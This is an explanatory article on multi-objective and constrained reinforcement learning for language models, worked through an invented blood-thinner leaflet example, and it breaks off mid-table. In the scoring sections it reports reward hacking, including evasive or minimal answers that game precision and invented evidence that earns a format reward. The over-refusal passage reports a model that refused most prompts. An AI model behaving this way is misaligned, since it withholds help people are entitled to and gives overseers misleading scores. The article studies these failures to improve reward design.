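# Multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning for text generation where errors are costly

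## Training a language model on several objectives: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. The standard form uses one score. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several scores, one for each thing the designers care about, and constrained reinforcement learning maximises one score while keeping others within a stated limit. Both also apply outside text generation. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give examples from reservoirs, where power generation competes with irrigation and flood control, and from medicine, where doctors want an effective treatment with few side effects.

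Developers now apply the same ideas to language models, which are programs that write text one word fragment (a token) at a time. These ideas are most clearly needed where a mistake can harm the reader, as in a discharge letter, a legal notice or an evacuation order. Such a text can be well written, correct and complete and still contain a sentence that gets someone hurt.

### Four drafts of one leaflet

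Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write take-home instructions for a patient starting a blood thinner, a drug that makes blood clot less easily. Every clinical detail and score in this example is invented, and none of it is medical guidance. The model receives the patient's record and a protocol with five steps in a fixed order: name the drug, say why the patient takes it, list the signs of bleeding with a phone number to call, give the dose and time, and give the date of the next blood test.

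The hospital cares about four objectives. *Fluency* is how readable and well formed the text is. *Factual accuracy* is whether its claims are true or supported by the supplied evidence, which here is the record. *Procedural fidelity* is whether the text, or the reasoning behind it, follows the required steps in the required order. *Safety* is whether a reader could act on the text without coming to harm. The model writes four drafts, each of which fails on exactly one objective.

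| Draft | What is wrong with it | Fluency | Accuracy | Procedure | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One long sentence of ward abbreviations | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| B | Misstates why the doctor prescribed the drug and on which day treatment began | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| C | Puts the signs of bleeding last instead of third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| D | Lists the signs and the number, then adds that a bleeding patient can wait until Monday to ring | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

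The last three scores are fractions: three of B's five factual claims are correct, four of C's five steps still follow one another in the prescribed order, and four of D's five instructions are safe. In real drafts, a single error often lowers more than one score. A wrong dose, for example, would lower both accuracy and safety.

### From a score to a changed model

The record and the protocol together form the *prompt*, $x$, and the leaflet is the *response*, $y$. The *policy* is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A *scorer* produces the scores, and can be a learned model, a rule-based check (are the five steps in order?) or another language model acting as judge. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a response is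 on one objective, and training tries to raise its average. A *cost* measures how bad a response is, and training tries to keep it within a limit.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the average reward and point out that it has just two factors, the probability of each response under the policy and the reward that the response earns. With a fixed scorer, then, training can raise the average only by moving probability from worse responses to better ones. Each *update* is a small change to $\theta$ in the direction

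$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right].$$

To apply the formula, we sample some responses, compute the change to $\theta$ that would make each one more likely, and weight that change by the response's reward. The formula uses only the scorer's output, so the scorer can be a twenty-line checklist program just as well as a neural network.

Raw rewards are poor weights, however. All four leaflets have positive totals, so an update weighted by totals would push the policy towards every one of them, including D. Subtracting the policy's average reward from the same starting point fixes this. The difference, called the *advantage*, is positive for a response that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse. Subtracting this baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one, and removes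 a good deal of noise.

### The KL penalty

Most training of this kind adds a brake. The objective, in the form that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, is average reward minus β times a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

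At the objective's known optimum, each response has probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so a smaller β gives differences in reward more influence. For example, draft C's total reward is 0.6 higher than draft A's. If the reference model writes both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 6 writes C 1.1 times as often as A, so training has hardly changed anything. The ratio is 2.7 at β = 0.6 and about 400 at β = 0.1.

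Training needs to penalise drift because the scorer only approximates what people want. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which the AI company Anthropic split its human preference data in half, trained one scorer on each half, and then trained policies against the first scorer while measuring them with the second. The two scorers gave similar scores early in training, but at high rewards the first scored the policies higher than the second did.

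Wang and colleagues note that two recent systems, OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral, drop the penalty, and that OLMo 3's developers found no over-optimisation as a result. But Mistral trained Magistral only on problems with verifiable solutions, such as mathematics and code. A leaflet has no single correct answer to check it against, so the case for dropping the penalty does not obviously apply to leaflets.

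### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict reward, and computes advantages by comparing the rewards obtained with that network's predictions. It makes several passes over each batch of samples and clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, for example to the range 0.8 to 1.2, which removes any gain from a larger change.

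For a language model, the value network is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value network.

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to one prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Score each response, which yields rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
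3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Assign $A_i$ to every token of response $i$.
5. Change $\theta$ so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, using PPO's clipping and subtracting β times an estimate of the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.
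6. Sample a new group from the updated policy and repeat.

Step 5 estimates the KL divergence for each token as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative. If the policy has doubled a token's probability relative to the reference model, $q$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. PPO-based training of language models normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages. GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward, so the advantages depend on the rewards alone.

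Now let the four leaflets be a group, with their totals as rewards: 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 3.8. The average is 3.6, and the deviations from it are −0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.24; dividing by $G-1 = 3$ and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.283. The advantages are

- A: −1.41
- B: 0
- C: +0.71
- D: +0.71

(Dividing by $G-1$ matches the figures that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) print in *GDPO*, a study of GRPO with several rewards. Wang and colleagues divide by $G$, which would make these values −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82.) So the update strongly discourages the ugly but harmless draft, neither encourages nor discourages the one with two false statements, and encourages the one that tells a bleeding patient to wait exactly as much as the one with a misplaced paragraph.

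Coarser scoring adds a different problem. If each scorer only passed or failed a draft, all four leaflets would total 3 out of 4. Equal rewards within a group produce zero advantages, as Wang and colleagues note, so the policy would learn nothing from four quite different mistakes.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and scalarization

The totals don't show which objective failed. A *reward vector*, $(r_1, \dots, r_k)$, instead keeps a separate score for each objective. Draft D's reward vector is (1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8).

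One response *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose draft E repeats D's bad advice in broken grammar and scores (0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8). D dominates E, so we can reject E without deciding how much fluency matters. None of A, B, C and D dominates another, because each scores lowest of the four on a different objective. Ranking the draft in ward shorthand against the one with dangerous advice therefore requires a judgement about which objective matters more.

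The same comparison works for whole policies once each has an average score per objective. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) defines a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy's vector of averages dominates its own, and the *Pareto front* as the set of outcomes that such policies reach. On the front, no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three leaflet-writing policies are equally accurate and safe. Policy A averages 0.9 on fluency and 0.7 on procedure, B averages 0.7 and 0.9, and C averages 0.6 and 0.8. B dominates C, and A and B are both on the front if no other attainable policy dominates either of them.

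A *scalarization* is any rule that turns several scores into one number. The most common is the *weighted sum*, $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_k r_k$, and the totals in the table use a weight of 1 for every objective. The effect of the weights on the ranking is harder to predict than it looks. In the table, D ranks below A only if safety has more than four times the weight of each of the other objectives.

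The set of Pareto-optimal policies always contains a best policy for any scalarization whose result rises whenever one objective's score rises and the others stay the same, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A hospital could therefore, in principle, find this set first and debate priorities afterwards, though the same paper warns that the set can become too large to learn.

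For rules other than the weighted sum, the result depends on whether one averages the scores before or after combining them. Suppose the rule is "take the lowest score" and a policy writes A half the time and B half the time. Its average fluency is 0.6 and its average accuracy is 0.8, so the lowest average is 0.6. The lowest scores of the individual leaflets are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The figure of 0.4 is closer to what patients experience, because each patient receives only one leaflet.

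### A limit instead of a weight

The hospital may not want to trade safety for anything. It can then define a cost $c(x,y)$ that equals 1 if a leaflet contains an instruction that could bring harm and 0 otherwise, and set a *limit* $d$, the highest average cost that the trained policy may have:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\,c(x,y)\,] \le d.$$

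With $d$ = 0.01, at most one leaflet in a hundred may contain such an instruction. In the group of four, only D incurs a cost, so the average cost is 0.25, far over the limit. Better prose elsewhere does not offset it. Training commonly enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the average cost is too high. Because the limit applies to the average, it still permits one bad leaflet in a hundred.

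*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for caregiving, shows why one might leave safety out of a sum of rewards. In its setting, one existing method normalises five rewards separately, including one for safety, and then adds them. A run that scores 8 on its goal but violates safety could then receive a higher advantage than a safe run that scores 5.

### Real and apparent conflicts

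Some objectives conflict by nature. A leaflet that covers more is longer, so even an expert pharmacist with plenty of time would have to choose between coverage and brevity. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) gives informativeness against conciseness as a standard case. Liu and colleagues describe accuracy and a length limit in mathematical reasoning as "implicitly competing" rewards.

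Other conflicts come from the scorer. If the safety scorer marked down every mention of bleeding, safety would appear to oppose the third step of the protocol, and a better scorer would make the opposition disappear. Something close to this turns up in experiments. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that trained on the harmlessness score alone refused most prompts, and came out with the highest harmlessness and the lowest helpfulness. Declining a legitimate request in this way is *over-refusal*. The scorer evidently had no objection to it, but a patient who goes home without instructions is not safe. (That last step is an extrapolation: the experiment concerned general helpfulness and harm, not medical text.)

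Wang and colleagues summarise a 2022 Anthropic study in which a scorer trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse also held. A single scorer trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both well, and larger scorers were less affected by changes in the mixture. This shows that one model can recognise both qualities, but not that a policy can always produce text with both.

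Objectives can also conflict because the policy is weak. In the leaflet task, a draft could score 1.0 on every objective and dominate A, B, C and D. But GRPO reinforces only drafts that the policy samples, so if it never samples that one, the four flawed drafts look like the front. Whether a trade-off appears can therefore depend on model size. Anthropic trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human preferences. This training lowered the smaller models' results on standard language benchmarks but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them.

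Before debating the weights, the hospital can have a pharmacist write the leaflet and run it through the same scorers. If the pharmacist's version beats all four drafts on every score, the policy is the problem. If the pharmacist's leaflet is clearly good but still scores badly, the problem is in the scorers.

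## What a single reward can and cannot express

Even with sound scorers, a policy may have to give up some usefulness to gain safety. Critics of single-number training make two claims about this situation, often without separating them. They say that a weighted sum of the scores is inadequate, and that any single number is. An example with three short answers is enough to support the first claim. The second is true of some goals, but much of it does not apply to text generation.

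### An answer that no weights select

A patient on a blood thinner asks whether she can take a common painkiller with it. The policy can give three answers. Each has two scores, again invented, first for usefulness (how much it helps with her question) and then for safety.

- A gives her a dose and leaves out the risk of bleeding: (1, 0).
- B hints at the risk and gives vague advice: (0.4, 0.4).
- C tells her to ask a pharmacist and nothing else: (0, 1).

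If usefulness has a weight of $w$ and safety has a weight of $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, then answer A scores $w$, C scores $1-w$, and B always scores 0.4. Since $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so A or C beats B whatever $w$ is. As $w$ rises past 0.5, the best answer switches directly from C to A.

Yet neither A nor C dominates B, so B is on the Pareto front of the three answers. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar case from mining. One site yields only the first of two minerals, another only the second, and a third yields both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the mixed site, for instance because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no prices per kilo make it the best choice. The survey calls the policies that are best for some set of weights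 the *convex hull*. The Pareto front contains these and can contain others, such as B, which on a graph lies below the straight line from A to C.

If the hospital prefers B and wants one fixed answer to this question, a weighted sum will never select it, but other scalarizations do. Rating each answer by its lowest score gives B 0.4 and the other two 0. Multiplying the scores gives B 0.16 and the other two 0.

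### Valuing the average or valuing each response

However, a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B on both objectives. If policies are judged by their averages, a weighted sum therefore loses nothing by not choosing B. More generally, Roijers and colleagues show that if policies may randomise, mixtures of policies from the convex hull are enough to maximise any scalarization of the averages that rises with each objective.

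But half the patients who ask about the painkiller now receive a dose with no warning. Whether that matters depends, as it did with the leaflets, on whether one averages the scores before or after applying the scalarization, $u$. *Average-based valuation* applies it to the averages:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\,r_1\,], \dots, \mathbb{E}[\,r_k\,]\big).$$

*Per-response valuation* applies it to each response:

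$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(r_1, \dots, r_k)\,\big].$$

(The research literature calls these "scalarised expected returns" and "expected scalarised returns".) With the lowest score as the rule, they disagree about the coin-flipping policy as much as they possibly could:

| Policy | Average scores | Lowest of the averages | Average of the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
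| Always C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, C half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the order matters only for nonlinear rules. This is one reason the question is easy to overlook. A team that switches from weights to a minimum has to choose an order, which it didn't have to do before.

According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), most multi-objective research evaluates average results, which is correct when a policy runs many times and the user cares about the average. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the opposite case with a patient's treatment plan. The plan trades a cure against side effects, and each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average, as in the painkiller question.

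However, some things a hospital cares about depend on the average across responses. Sending a caller to the emergency department may be right for that caller, but a policy that sends a third of all callers there will fill the department, a problem that can't be seen in any single response. A hospital will probably want to value each response separately for harm to the reader, but value the average across responses for load on its own services.

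### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The wider debate goes back to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned openings, tactics and endgames without a separate objective for any of them. AlphaZero's reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A footnote distinguishes this hypothesis from Sutton's, which is about which goals a reward can represent rather than which abilities emerge from pursuing one.

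Silver and colleagues do, however, briefly take a position on Sutton's question, writing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. They also treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to all of this. They argue that reward vectors are more general because a single reward is just a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also handle single rewards, but not the reverse. They accept that a single reward could account for some abilities, such as imitation, but doubt that it accounts for the full use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep their trust.

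Vamplew and colleagues make two theoretical arguments against scalar rewards. The first is that linear weightings miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front, such as B. This is correct, but it only counts against weighted sums. When they infer that a scalar reward may be inadequate, they overlook other scalars, such as the minimum, which selects B. The second argument is that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* ordering, in which one objective has strict priority and the next only breaks ties. This argument applies to all scalars and needs a closer look.

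### Why strict priority breaks the continuity axiom

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to state exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. For a language model, a history can be a prompt with its finished response, and a policy supplies the distribution. Four axioms from the theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, then do most of the work:

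- *Completeness*: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- *Independence*: a preference for P over Q survives when we mix both, in the same proportion, with the same R.
- *Continuity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

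Preferences obey all four if and only if we can assign each history a number, its *utility*, so that the preferred distribution always has the higher average utility.

Continuity fails when safety has strict priority over usefulness and policies are compared by their average scores. Three new answers show this. With usefulness again listed first, P scores (1, 1), Q scores (0, 1) and R scores (1, 0). P beats Q because they tie on safety and P is more useful, and Q beats R on safety. Continuity requires a probability $p$ at which giving P with probability $p$, and R otherwise, is exactly as good as always giving Q. The average safety of that mixture is $p$, so it loses to Q whenever $p$ is below 1. At $p = 1$ the mixture is just P, which beats Q, so no value of $p$ makes the two equally good.

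Suppose answer P is useful and safe, Q is safe but not useful, and R is useful but unsafe. If a single reward ranks them in that order, some mixture of P and R always earns the same average reward as Q. For example, if the reward is usefulness plus 1,000 times safety, P earns 1,001, Q earns 1,000 and R earns 1. A mixture that gives P with probability $p$ and R otherwise averages $1 + 1000p$, which equals Q's reward at $p = 0.999$. At that point, one unsafe answer in a thousand is offset by the usefulness of the others. A larger weight on safety moves the break-even point closer to 1, but no finite weight makes it reach 1.

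A single reward can often rank individual responses lexicographically, with safety first. If a checklist scores usefulness and safety from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are only 121 possible pairs of scores, and usefulness plus 11 times safety puts them in the right order. One step of safety is then worth 1.1, while usefulness can never add more than 1. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar cannot represent this order when scores vary continuously. With coarse scores, it fails only when we compare averages or gambles.

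I would not call this a serious defect in scalars.

Giving average safety strict priority over average usefulness would require the hospital to make every answer useless if that avoided one unsafe answer in a trillion. Few hospitals would accept that. Anyone who wants strict priority anyway has to give up the axiom. Bowling and colleagues mention that Hausner gave it up in 1953 and got utilities with several dimensions. Algorithms that train for strict priorities exist, but they have to handle the objectives separately.

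Limits on averages can violate a different axiom, independence. Suppose the hospital in the painkiller example wants the most useful policy whose average safety is at least 0.5. Always answering C meets the limit and always answering A does not, so the hospital prefers C. If each policy is then mixed half and half with C, the C policy stays at (0, 1) and the A policy becomes (0.5, 0.5). The mixed A policy meets the limit and is more useful, so the hospital's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal in a small environment with two actions, and a similar counterexample to continuity.

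They conclude that such constrained goals do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes", but one could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow. An institution that limits harm across its answers has a reason to care how much of that limit other answers have used, while an individual patient does not. This is again the difference between valuing averages and valuing individual responses.

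### Step-by-step rewards and whole responses

The four axioms guarantee a utility for each complete history. Reinforcement learning often gives rewards along the way instead, and usually assumes that they are *Markovian*, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state and action. To guarantee rewards of this kind, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the preference between them by a factor that depends on the step, but may not change it otherwise.

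Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility. Bowling and colleagues find this unsatisfactory in general because it requires remembering everything that has happened, but for a leaflet that is only a page of text.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markovian reward can express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether a particular task has one. In one of its counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues retell, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and a policy is acceptable only if it chooses a different action in each state. A drug leaflet poses a similar problem. It may use the drug's brand name or its generic name, but it should use the same one throughout. Because either name is fine on its own, a scorer that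 evaluates one sentence at a time can't enforce this, but one that evaluates the whole leaflet can.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about several objectives. They define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best policy and so the reward must rank the imperfect ones correctly too. They also explain that requiring only the right policy to rank first would make the question trivial, since some reward can do that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. When the reward must match the full ranking, a single Markovian reward can express a goal that depends on the policy's average rewards only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the lowest average, counting how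 many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one average subject to a limit on another.

Skalse and Abate also examine attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The standard way to model this is to apply a concave function such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the guaranteed reward and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. They show that, if future rewards keep at least half their value at each step, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a transformation across all possible sequences of states and actions. This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues' remark about risk.

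For text, though, both can be right. Treat the whole response as one action, as GRPO does when it scores a finished response and gives every token the same advantage. The reward can then be any function of the finished text. *Any fixed rule for valuing a response, however nonlinear, is itself a scalar reward*:

$$r(x,y) = u\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_k(x,y)\big).$$

With the minimum as $u$, the painkiller answers earn 0, 0.4 and 0, the coin-flipping policy earns 0 on average, and ordinary single-reward training favours B. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because their objective takes the minimum after averaging each score over the policy's answers. A square root of the final score works the same way.

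The conclusion also holds if we treat each token as a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so the possible texts form a tree, and Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped problem the transformed reward can take any form. They set this exception aside because designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and because the reward would not carry over to another environment. Neither objection is strong when an action only adds a token to the text. For a conversation with several turns, the same approach requires a scorer that reads the whole transcript.

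A single reward can therefore express goals that concern one response at a time, though the right rule for computing it may be hard to find. Vamplew and colleagues argue that designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything. A designer can do this and still train on a scalar by first specifying $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and then choosing a rule $u$ to combine them.

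### What a single number leaves out

A reward for single responses cannot express a limit on a rate, because the rate is a property of the policy. Fixing the penalty weight at its optimal value does not solve this. In the painkiller case with average safety of at least 0.5, the best policy mixes A and C equally, and the corresponding weight on safety is 1. But at that weight A, C and every mixture of them earn 1, so training could settle on always giving A, which breaks the limit completely. With a slightly higher weight, C becomes the only best answer. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains that when the weights are fixed at their optimal values, the policies that maximise the combined reward include the solution, but generally also many that do not solve the problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places limits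 of this kind in a larger class of goals that no fixed reward on states and actions can express.

The KL penalty reduces the problem. With it, the optimal policy is unique, and answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes A and C equally often, a safety weight of 1 leaves them equally common. At β = 0.1, a weight of 1.1 makes C 2.7 times as common as A. A fixed weight can therefore produce a chosen rate, but the rate also depends on how the reference model behaves, so developers have to measure it and adjust the weight.

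Meeting a limit by randomising decisions is also awkward to defend. According to the blog post, randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and explanation. If two patients had identical records and only one got a warning, they could reasonably ask why. A language model can avoid randomising by giving risky answers to some kinds of prompt and safe answers to others. The average looks the same, but the harm falls on the people whose kinds of question get risky answers.

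A single number also hides which objective failed. Under equal weights A and C both total 1, and under the minimum both score 0, although one is dangerous and the other merely unhelpful. Vamplew and colleagues count diagnosis among the main benefits of reward vectors, since a reviewer can see which trade-off the system made and what a different one would have produced. Merging objectives can also cause problems before training. Safe RLHF, which uses separate scorers for helpfulness and harm, found that annotators agreed more when they judged the two separately. During training, GRPO treats different failures alike if their totals are equal, as it did with leaflets C and D. Developers who need the separate scores only for diagnosis can train on one number and log each objective's score.

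The trade-off between objectives may also need to change. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that balances travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and planners can't compute a new plan each time. In another version, a faster train line would spoil a view, and a committee can't agree on what the view is worth. In both cases, the solution is to find the good policies first and settle priorities afterwards. This also helps because, according to Roijers and colleagues, comparing real alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs.

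If the hospital has kept the separate scores, it can recompute the totals under new priorities without scoring anything again. The policy is harder to change because training has built the old trade-off into its probabilities. The hospital must retrain the policy unless it prepared for several trade-offs in advance.

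## Scoring fluency, facts, procedure and safety separately

Separate scores help only if each one measures the quality it is named for. This is harder to ensure in training than in ordinary evaluation, because the policy writes several responses to every prompt and the updates favour whichever score highest, including those that score well for the wrong reason. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The ways a policy can exploit a score depend mostly on what the scorer reads, which may be the response alone or also a reference answer, the evidence or a description of the procedure.

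### Fluency

The oldest scorers count shared wording. They take the response and a reference text by an expert, and return a higher number the more wording the two have in common. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, use such a score as one reward in HiMed-RL, a method for training a model of 3 billion parameters to write radiology reports from medical images. Their formula follows BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

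$$r_{\text{wording}} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1-\hat{L}/L}\right)\,\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\, p_n.$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and the $w_n$ are fixed weights. The first factor penalises a response whose length $L$ is less than the reference length $\hat{L}$.

Suppose the reference text, a pharmacist's leaflet, reads "Take one tablet each evening. Do not take a double dose", and the policy's output leaves out "not". All ten words of the output occur in the reference, as do eight of its nine two-word runs, six of its eight three-word runs and four of its seven four-word runs. With equal weights these average 0.80, and the penalty for being one word short reduces the reward to 0.73. The sentence "Have a single pill every night, and never double up" gives the right instruction but receives a reward of 0.05.

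A *preference model* scores text without a reference text. It is trained on pairs of responses, each marked with the one people preferred, and then gives any prompt and response a single score. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one for readability and general quality, and a separate checklist for facts. It also adds a reward for correct formatting and a penalty for excessive length. A preference model learns to reward anything the raters liked, so a confident tone can raise the score of a false statement. A hospital could narrow the model to fluency by showing raters pairs of leaflets with the same content in different words.

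HiMed-RL's second reward, which targets medical concepts, combines two more overlap measures with a bonus for each term from a fixed medical vocabulary. The bonus depends only on whether the term occurs in the report, so by the formula "no pneumonia" gets the same bonus as "pneumonia", whatever the X-ray shows. A cap on the total keeps the policy from increasing its reward indefinitely by adding terms.

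The third reward comes from a larger language model that grades each report against the reference for accuracy, relevance and completeness. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the word-level rewards and shifts it to the third reward over about 10,000 steps. One report from the early phase scored high on wording even though it described both "diffuse interstitial opacities" and clear lungs. After the shift, the trained model's report on the same case was coherent and agreed with the reference.

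The measured gains are smaller than that example suggests. Shifting the weights raised RaTEScore, a measure of medical accuracy that is not among the rewards, from 0.525 with fixed equal weights to 0.544. Wang and colleagues also tested removing the judge, but they measured the effect with ROUGE-L, an overlap score that is part of the reward. On their main dataset, ROUGE-L was 0.258 without the judge and 0.271 with it, which is weak evidence that the reports became more accurate.

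### Factual accuracy

A claim-by-claim checker splits a text into separate statements, looks up evidence for each one and decides whether the evidence supports it. The usual score is *precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. Draft B of the leaflet, with three correct claims out of five, has a precision of 0.6. (A claim can agree with the patient's record and still be false if the record is out of date, so the evidence needs checking too.)

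Precision is a poor reward, though it is a sensible way to measure a finished text. Suppose the policy could make three claims about a drug, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 of being right. If it makes all three, its expected precision is 0.91. Leaving out the third raises this to 0.97, and making only the first raises it to 0.99. Any claim that is less certain than the average of the others lowers the score, so the best strategy is to state only the surest fact. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this as a way to hack the reward, and notes that earlier training for precision tended to make responses shorter and less detailed.

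An evasive answer can score even higher. "Ask your pharmacist about this medicine" contains no claim to check, so its precision is zero divided by zero. If the scoring program returns 1 in that case, the policy can get a perfect precision score on any question by evading it.

One remedy is to reward detail as well. Let each supported claim earn 1 point and each unsupported claim lose $c$ points. A claim with probability $p$ of being right then adds $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

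$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$, the policy gains expected reward by stating any claim that is more likely true than false. With $c = 9$, the claim must be over 90% likely to be true, and with $c = 99$, over 99%. The hospital can therefore set the required certainty by choosing $c$. But the rule rewards every true statement, even an irrelevant one about the history of the drug's discovery. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also reports that, with a reward that took account of detail, a response could be long, detailed and accurate without addressing the question.

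Scoring an answer against a checklist of the facts it should contain deals with both problems, because the answer loses points for omissions and gains none for irrelevant truths. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* prepares its factual checklists before training. This also saves time, since *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found existing claim-by-claim methods too slow to compute rewards during training. However, a checklist can't catch a false statement about something that isn't on it, so a leaflet also needs a precision check.

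### Procedural fidelity: checking the form

Procedure is harder to score than facts because the scorer must look at how the parts of a text depend on one another. The cheapest approach requires a fixed layout and checks for it. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, do this in Clinical-objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), a variant of GRPO that they used to train a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions. The reward is

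$$r = 10\, r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for the correct option. The reasoning reward is 1 if the response puts its analysis and conclusion in separately marked sections, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency reward discourages irrelevant tokens, such as text in another language.

Gu and colleagues intend the reasoning reward to encourage faithful reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether the analysis is true. A response that invents a blood result in its analysis and cites it in its conclusion earns the full reward of 1.5.

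However, they had language-model judges look for invented content afterwards. These results are for MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The last column is the ratio of hallucinations to correct claims.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct, relevant claims per response | Hallucinations per response | Hallucinations per correct claim |
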